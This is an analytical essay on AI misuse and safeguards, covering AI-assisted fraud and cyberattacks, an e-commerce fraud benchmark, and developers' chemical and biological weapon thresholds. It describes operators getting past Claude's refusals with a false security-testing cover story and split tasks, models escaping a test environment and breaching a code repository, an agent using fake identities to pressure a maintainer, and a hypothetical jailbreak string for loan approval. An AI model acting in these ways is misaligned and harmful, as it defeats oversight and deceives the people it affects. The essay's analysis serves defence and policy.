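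These rules give companies a reason to supervise their systems, but they deal only with compensation. Criminal fraud generally requires proof that somebody meant to deceive. If a manager set only a profit target and the system falsified the accounts, prosecutors may find that no one intended to deceive. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that people take advantage of being removed from the deception in this way.

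Offenders who direct AI systems can still go to prison if the police find them. Finding them has become harder in one respect, because the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, according to Anthropic. One ShinyHunters affiliate also ran attacks for about three weeks on an AI account key stolen from a victim, which would have pointed investigators at the wrong customer. But the same circle made elementary mistakes, and one member exposed his own server's address.

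When an AI system offends without instructions, there is no human offender to prosecute. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports, citing CyberScoop, that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into part of a large online code repository. Threatening the models with prosecution would have been pointless. Pressure on the company can still work, and OpenAI has since trained a newer model on a simulation of the incident.

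Warnings in a prompt also sometimes change what an AI system does, though they worked better in the coffee-trading simulation than on auction sellers under pressure. This effect need not come from fear, so we can't assume that heavier or more certain penalties would lead to fewer offences, as they usually do with humans.

### Models that refuse

A gang that uses commercial AI has to work with helpers whose developer has trained them to be honest, an obstacle that a gang of humans doesn't face. Claude's training initially hindered the GTG-1002 campaign. The operators got round it by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A human contractor might also have believed the cover story, but would have had more chances to notice that something was wrong while working on one client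 for days, whereas each of Claude's sub-agents saw only its own part of the attack.

Refusal is therefore an obstacle that some offenders will fail to overcome. In Anthropic's report of September 2026, only one case of misuse involved its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The company credits its safeguards for the absence of malicious cyber activity on these models. Offenders may also have found cheaper models good enough.

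Strict refusals also hinder defenders, who need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI therefore gives vetted customers a more permissive model. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on access leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model.

### Defenders with the same tools

Automation also reduces the work for defenders. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the GTG-1002 campaign, and mapped its full extent in ten days while banning accounts and notifying victims. The campaign's speed made it effective but also helped to expose it, because it sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, faster than any human team could have typed them, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

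Defenders may gain most from finding weaknesses before attackers do. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of customers in November 2026, and that the company's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as highly severe. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

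Repairing a software flaw protects everyone who installs the repair, including people who have never heard of the attack. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to search their own code for flaws before they publish it. But maintainers have to examine each repair, and users then have to install it. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. CNA reports that Mozilla had begun to release its repairs, while CyberScoop, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, describes all the flaws as patched. Either way, an attacker with a similar model needs only one flaw that somebody has been slow to fix.

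A company can patch a flaw in its payment software, but no equivalent fix can make every pensioner sceptical of friendly strangers who might defraud them.

### Where offenders still depend on other people

These cases give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for defences outside the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. These tools belong to other companies, which may notice the misuse. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scams began with a lead from WhatsApp.

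AI also can't simply generate an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The campaign was elaborate but reached relatively small audiences. Writing more articles would not have helped much if few people were reading the existing ones.

Offenders can still reach an established outlet's audience, though, if its editors accept their work. An operation from Iran used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. By October 2026, about a dozen real outlets had published or syndicated nearly 100 of them. An editor could have stopped the scheme with little effort by phoning the author or asking a former employer about him. Presumably few did, because editors rarely had to wonder whether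 a real person had written a competent article.

In an AISI test in the summer of 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected it.

### AI systems as victims

A maintainer, editor or bank clerk who can refuse a request is a defence against offenders, and companies are starting to give such jobs to AI systems. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how 18 models cope with dishonest suppliers. Each model started with 100,000 yuan, ran online shops for a simulated year, and bought its stock by negotiating in writing. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some charged inflated prices or made-up fees, and others delivered too little or sent defective goods.

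All the models approached fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to those suppliers' share of the list, but they differed in how often they then placed an order. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered after 4.0% of these approaches, compared with 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fraudulent suppliers received 0.12% of Opus's spending and 18.48% of Sol's.

Sol still earned more than any other model, finishing with about 1.43 million yuan on average, compared with 259,000 for Opus. Fan and colleagues explain that the inflated prices were still within the range honest suppliers quoted, and that short deliveries contained most of the goods. A buyer could therefore lose a good deal to fraud and still make a large profit. Training a system to maximise profit may do little to make it a careful buyer, and the money it loses to fraudulent suppliers helps keep them in business.

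In 90 simulated years, the models paid only three fraudulent membership fees, the crudest trick they faced. More than half of the money they spent with fraudulent suppliers went on defective goods, the fraud that looked most like ordinary trade until the goods arrived. Human fraudsters also do best when they look normal, so training on many accounts of scams may protect a model mainly against the scams that people find easiest to describe.

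Experience didn't make the models more careful. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 came from cases in which a model had dealt with the same supplier over the same item at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers had a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. This is partly because the simulation didn't show models which supplier had sent a bad batch, which a human buyer might have discovered by inspecting the deliveries.

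These rankings are rough because each model had only five runs, and for 15 of the 18 models, the share lost to fraud varied between runs by more than its average. Fan and colleagues mostly work for Alibaba, whose models are among those they rank. They compare models only with each other, not with people, so their results can't show whether a company would lose more by replacing its human buyers with AI.

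Replacing loan officers with a language model could still change how losses are spread. Carlini imagines a bank that uses a language model to review loan applications. Somebody discovers a string of characters that makes the model approve a fraudulent application, and hundreds or thousands of people then use it to borrow millions of dollars each. A swindler who fools one loan officer has to start again with the next, who may be in a worse mood or have seen the trick before, but he would have to find a trick that works only once if the same model reviewed every application.

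## Known and novel weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are a harder test than fraud of the view that societies cope better with familiar harms. A bank that lends to swindlers can recover some of the money and change its procedures, but nobody can undo thousands of deaths. Two leading AI developers have already taken a position on this view, because their safety rules treat help with known weapons differently from help with new ones.

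### How the developers divide known weapons from novel ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. CB-2 covers only weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

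OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement, whether the agent is new or already regulated by governments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI still applying the April 2025 version in late October.

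These thresholds vary the user's skill along with the novelty of the weapon:

| | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | CB-1, High | no threshold |
| Expert or well-resourced team | no threshold | CB-2, Critical |

The higher levels therefore don't isolate novelty. A model that helps experts invent something is more worrying than one that helps beginners copy something, but part of the difference may come from the experts. Experts who want a known weapon have no threshold of their own, although a model able to help a beginner would presumably save them time too. They may not be a hypothetical group. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. (Work that could support a weapon can also have an innocent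 purpose.)

### What each level requires

At CB-1, Anthropic promises automated classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, continual searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and give policymakers proposals for early detection and response. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protections, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal a model, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

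These protections affect ordinary science. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted customers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. In early testing, version 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

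OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a higher standard. The halt can be short or unnecessary if the safeguards are ready. OpenAI strengthened its controls during the summer of 2026, designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September, and released it two days later.

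### Which models have reached them

By late 2026, both companies treated their leading models as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 in July, and did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, as having CB-1 capabilities. Astra is High but not Critical in biology and chemistry.

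Anthropic has become less sure whether its models reach CB-2. In June 2026, it said its decision on Mythos 5 was much less clear than its decisions on earlier models, and it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In the autumn, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold in May 2026, when it revised its definition of CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the earlier wording had covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one covers only replacing world-leading specialists. He called the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and criticised the assumption that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters. His objection seems fair. Anthropic's description of Mythos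 5 a month later is close to the earlier wording, so the model might have crossed the old threshold.

Outsiders also have trouble checking these decisions. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and notes that this evidence depends on labour-intensive exercises. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR identified dated from May 2026, several models earlier.

OpenAI has published more of its scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four written tests related to the High level, each with a threshold based on how well human experts do. Astra scored 56% on questions about what had gone wrong in a virology experiment, above the threshold of 31%. It scored 48% on a test of laboratory procedures that were not online, above the threshold of 36%, but fell short on a test about errors in published procedures. On the fourth test, about hands-on knowledge, it answered 63%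 of questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%. This method is deliberately cautious, so the High classification is partly a precaution.

Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for Critical, which concern biological design. One test asked it to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, and Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

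### Why the developers rank novel weapons higher

OpenAI's framework gives two reasons: a novel agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and society would have few safeguards against it. More generally, the framework describes High capabilities as significantly increasing existing risks, and Critical capabilities as creating a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". This distinction is close to the argument that people can prepare for harms they have met before.

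OpenAI is more explicit in the passage on cyberattacks, where it writes that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because "they are unpredictable and scarce". By "scarce", OpenAI presumably means that defenders have few examples to learn from, since rarity by itself would reduce the total harm.

Anthropic's reasoning depends more on who could build such a weapon. If few people have the expertise, and most of them would never help an attacker, that shortage protects everyone else. A model that could provide the same expertise would immediately remove that protection against every well-funded group that could get access to it.

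These are good reasons to expect a novel weapon to do more damage per use. They don't show that novel weapons are the greater danger overall, because far more people could attempt a known one. If each use of a novel weapon killed a hundred times as many people as a use of a known weapon, but attackers used it a thousandth as often, known weapons would cause ten times as many deaths. Neither company regards known weapons as a minor problem. OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and applies the term to both levels.

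### Whether a written recipe is enough

The human text used to train a model can include a great deal about known weapons. The danger this creates depends on how much of the necessary skill people have written down. OpenAI's working assumption is that one of the main obstacles to making a known biological or chemical weapon is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom put into words. For novel weapons, it expects coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens to be important obstacles.

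The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, several trained scientists and years of little police interference. Its attempts to spread biological agents caused no known deaths. Its chemists made a nerve agent, which members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

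Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that chemical weapons were probably more accessible to such groups than biological ones, and stressed the importance of hands-on knowledge that written instructions don't supply.

Aum's case supports the view that a recipe isn't enough to make a weapon, at least a biological one. But it is a single case, and a more disciplined group might avoid Aum's organisational mistakes. A language model might also give a future group expert tutoring across the scientific literature, which Aum's members didn't have. Even without producing the quantities it wanted, Aum carried out one of the worst terrorist attacks in Japan's history, using a type of chemical weapon that governments had known about for decades.

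### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models can supply the missing skill. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025 and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

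The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

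Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

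Suppose 20% of novices could complete a task using only the internet. The central estimate implies that about 28% could complete it with a language model, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%. So the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. A tenfold increase looks very unlikely for novices using these models.

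The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and its failure to find an effect of that size is not surprising. People with language models also got further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish, which might help a group that had more than eight weeks.

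Other results also suggest that tacit knowledge matters. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches more than a description does. The participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Their confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

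The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the evidence on current models comes mainly from written tests. The existing trial suggests that such tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat Astra as High.

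### Experts working on something new

There is newer evidence about experts, though it concerns plans on paper. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. On the virus problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

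But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. A system like this could save a team of experts weeks of reading without supplying the original idea that CB-2 is about.

That weakness may not last, and it may be specific to biology. Anthropic says the same underlying model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of which required a calculation that people had abandoned as too laborious. Physicists can check such a calculation on paper, but a biological design needs laboratory testing. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but he wanted Anthropic to state what result would have shown that it had, and he doubted that Anthropic's method would give warning before a model reached that threshold.

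### Defences against known agents

Doctors have descriptions of the illnesses that known agents cause, laboratories can test for many of them, and governments stockpile some vaccines and drugs. COVID-19 shows what happens without such preparation. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and that December regulators first authorised a vaccine that had passed large trials. It was the fastest vaccine ever developed for a new disease, but more than a million people had already died.

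The pandemic also showed that some defences work against agents nobody has seen before. Laboratories had tests within weeks of receiving the sequence, because the same testing method works for almost any virus. Masks and ventilation help whatever the virus is, just as offline backups help whatever the ransomware is. Defenders still lose time when a pathogen is unknown, which matters enormously when a disease spreads fast.

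Defences against known agents also have gaps. Many agents have no licensed vaccine. Where one exists, most people have usually not had it, because the disease is rare or no longer circulates, so stocks would have to reach them in time. Recognising a fast-acting chemical weapon helps only if the right treatment is already nearby. Aum's attack in Tokyo used a familiar type of agent, and thousands of people still needed medical attention that morning.

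Someone who wants to build a virus may need to buy DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. Like other forms of misuse detection, this screening may miss a threat that resembles nothing on the list.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested an intermediate case in *Science* in 2025. Working only on computers, they used AI tools to change the sequences of known harmful proteins in ways that might keep the proteins working. Existing screening software missed many of the altered versions. Its makers then updated it, and it caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to function. Defenders could make this repair because they knew which proteins to protect against, and they would have had no such starting point for a harmful protein with no known relative.

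Screening also depends on sellers doing it properly, and it has mostly been voluntary. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. Some may have improved their checks since. In the United States, a 2024 framework was meant to direct federally funded researchers to suppliers that screen their orders, but an executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. Screening is the safeguard that depends most directly on knowing the threat, and it has been unreliable even against well-known ones.

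### Removing the recipes from training data

If a model learns about weapons from text, developers could leave that text out of its training data. This is easier for weapons than for fraud, because technical writing about pathogens is specialised, while accounts of fraud appear in novels, newspapers and accountancy courses.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. To find that text, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small trained classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

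The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering could still make the models less useful for legitimate work on infectious disease, where the knowledge needed is closest to what the filter removes.

The most important result concerns open-weight models, which developers can train to refuse dangerous questions, but which anybody can download and usually retrain to answer them with a small amount of further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. An attacker would therefore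 need a large collection of the right documents, and someone able to assemble one probably already has considerable expertise.

The models in the experiment were small, and a far larger one might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. The experiment also measured what the models knew, not whether they would act on it. In Tice and colleagues' work, by contrast, text about AI changed the choices the models made.

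Filtering helps less against novel weapons, because nobody has written a recipe to remove. A developer could leave out the science from which a specialist might derive one, but people also use much of that science to design vaccines and drugs. Filtering therefore mainly defends against known weapons, which adds a little to the case that they are easier to handle than novel ones.

Filtering dangerous information out of training data still leaves a large gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had fetched it. A user who has found a document can also paste it in and ask the model to explain it. But the model may be unable to advise that user on problems the document doesn't mention, which a beginner would not know to look up. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, developers may gain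 more by removing discussions of failed experiments than by removing recipes.
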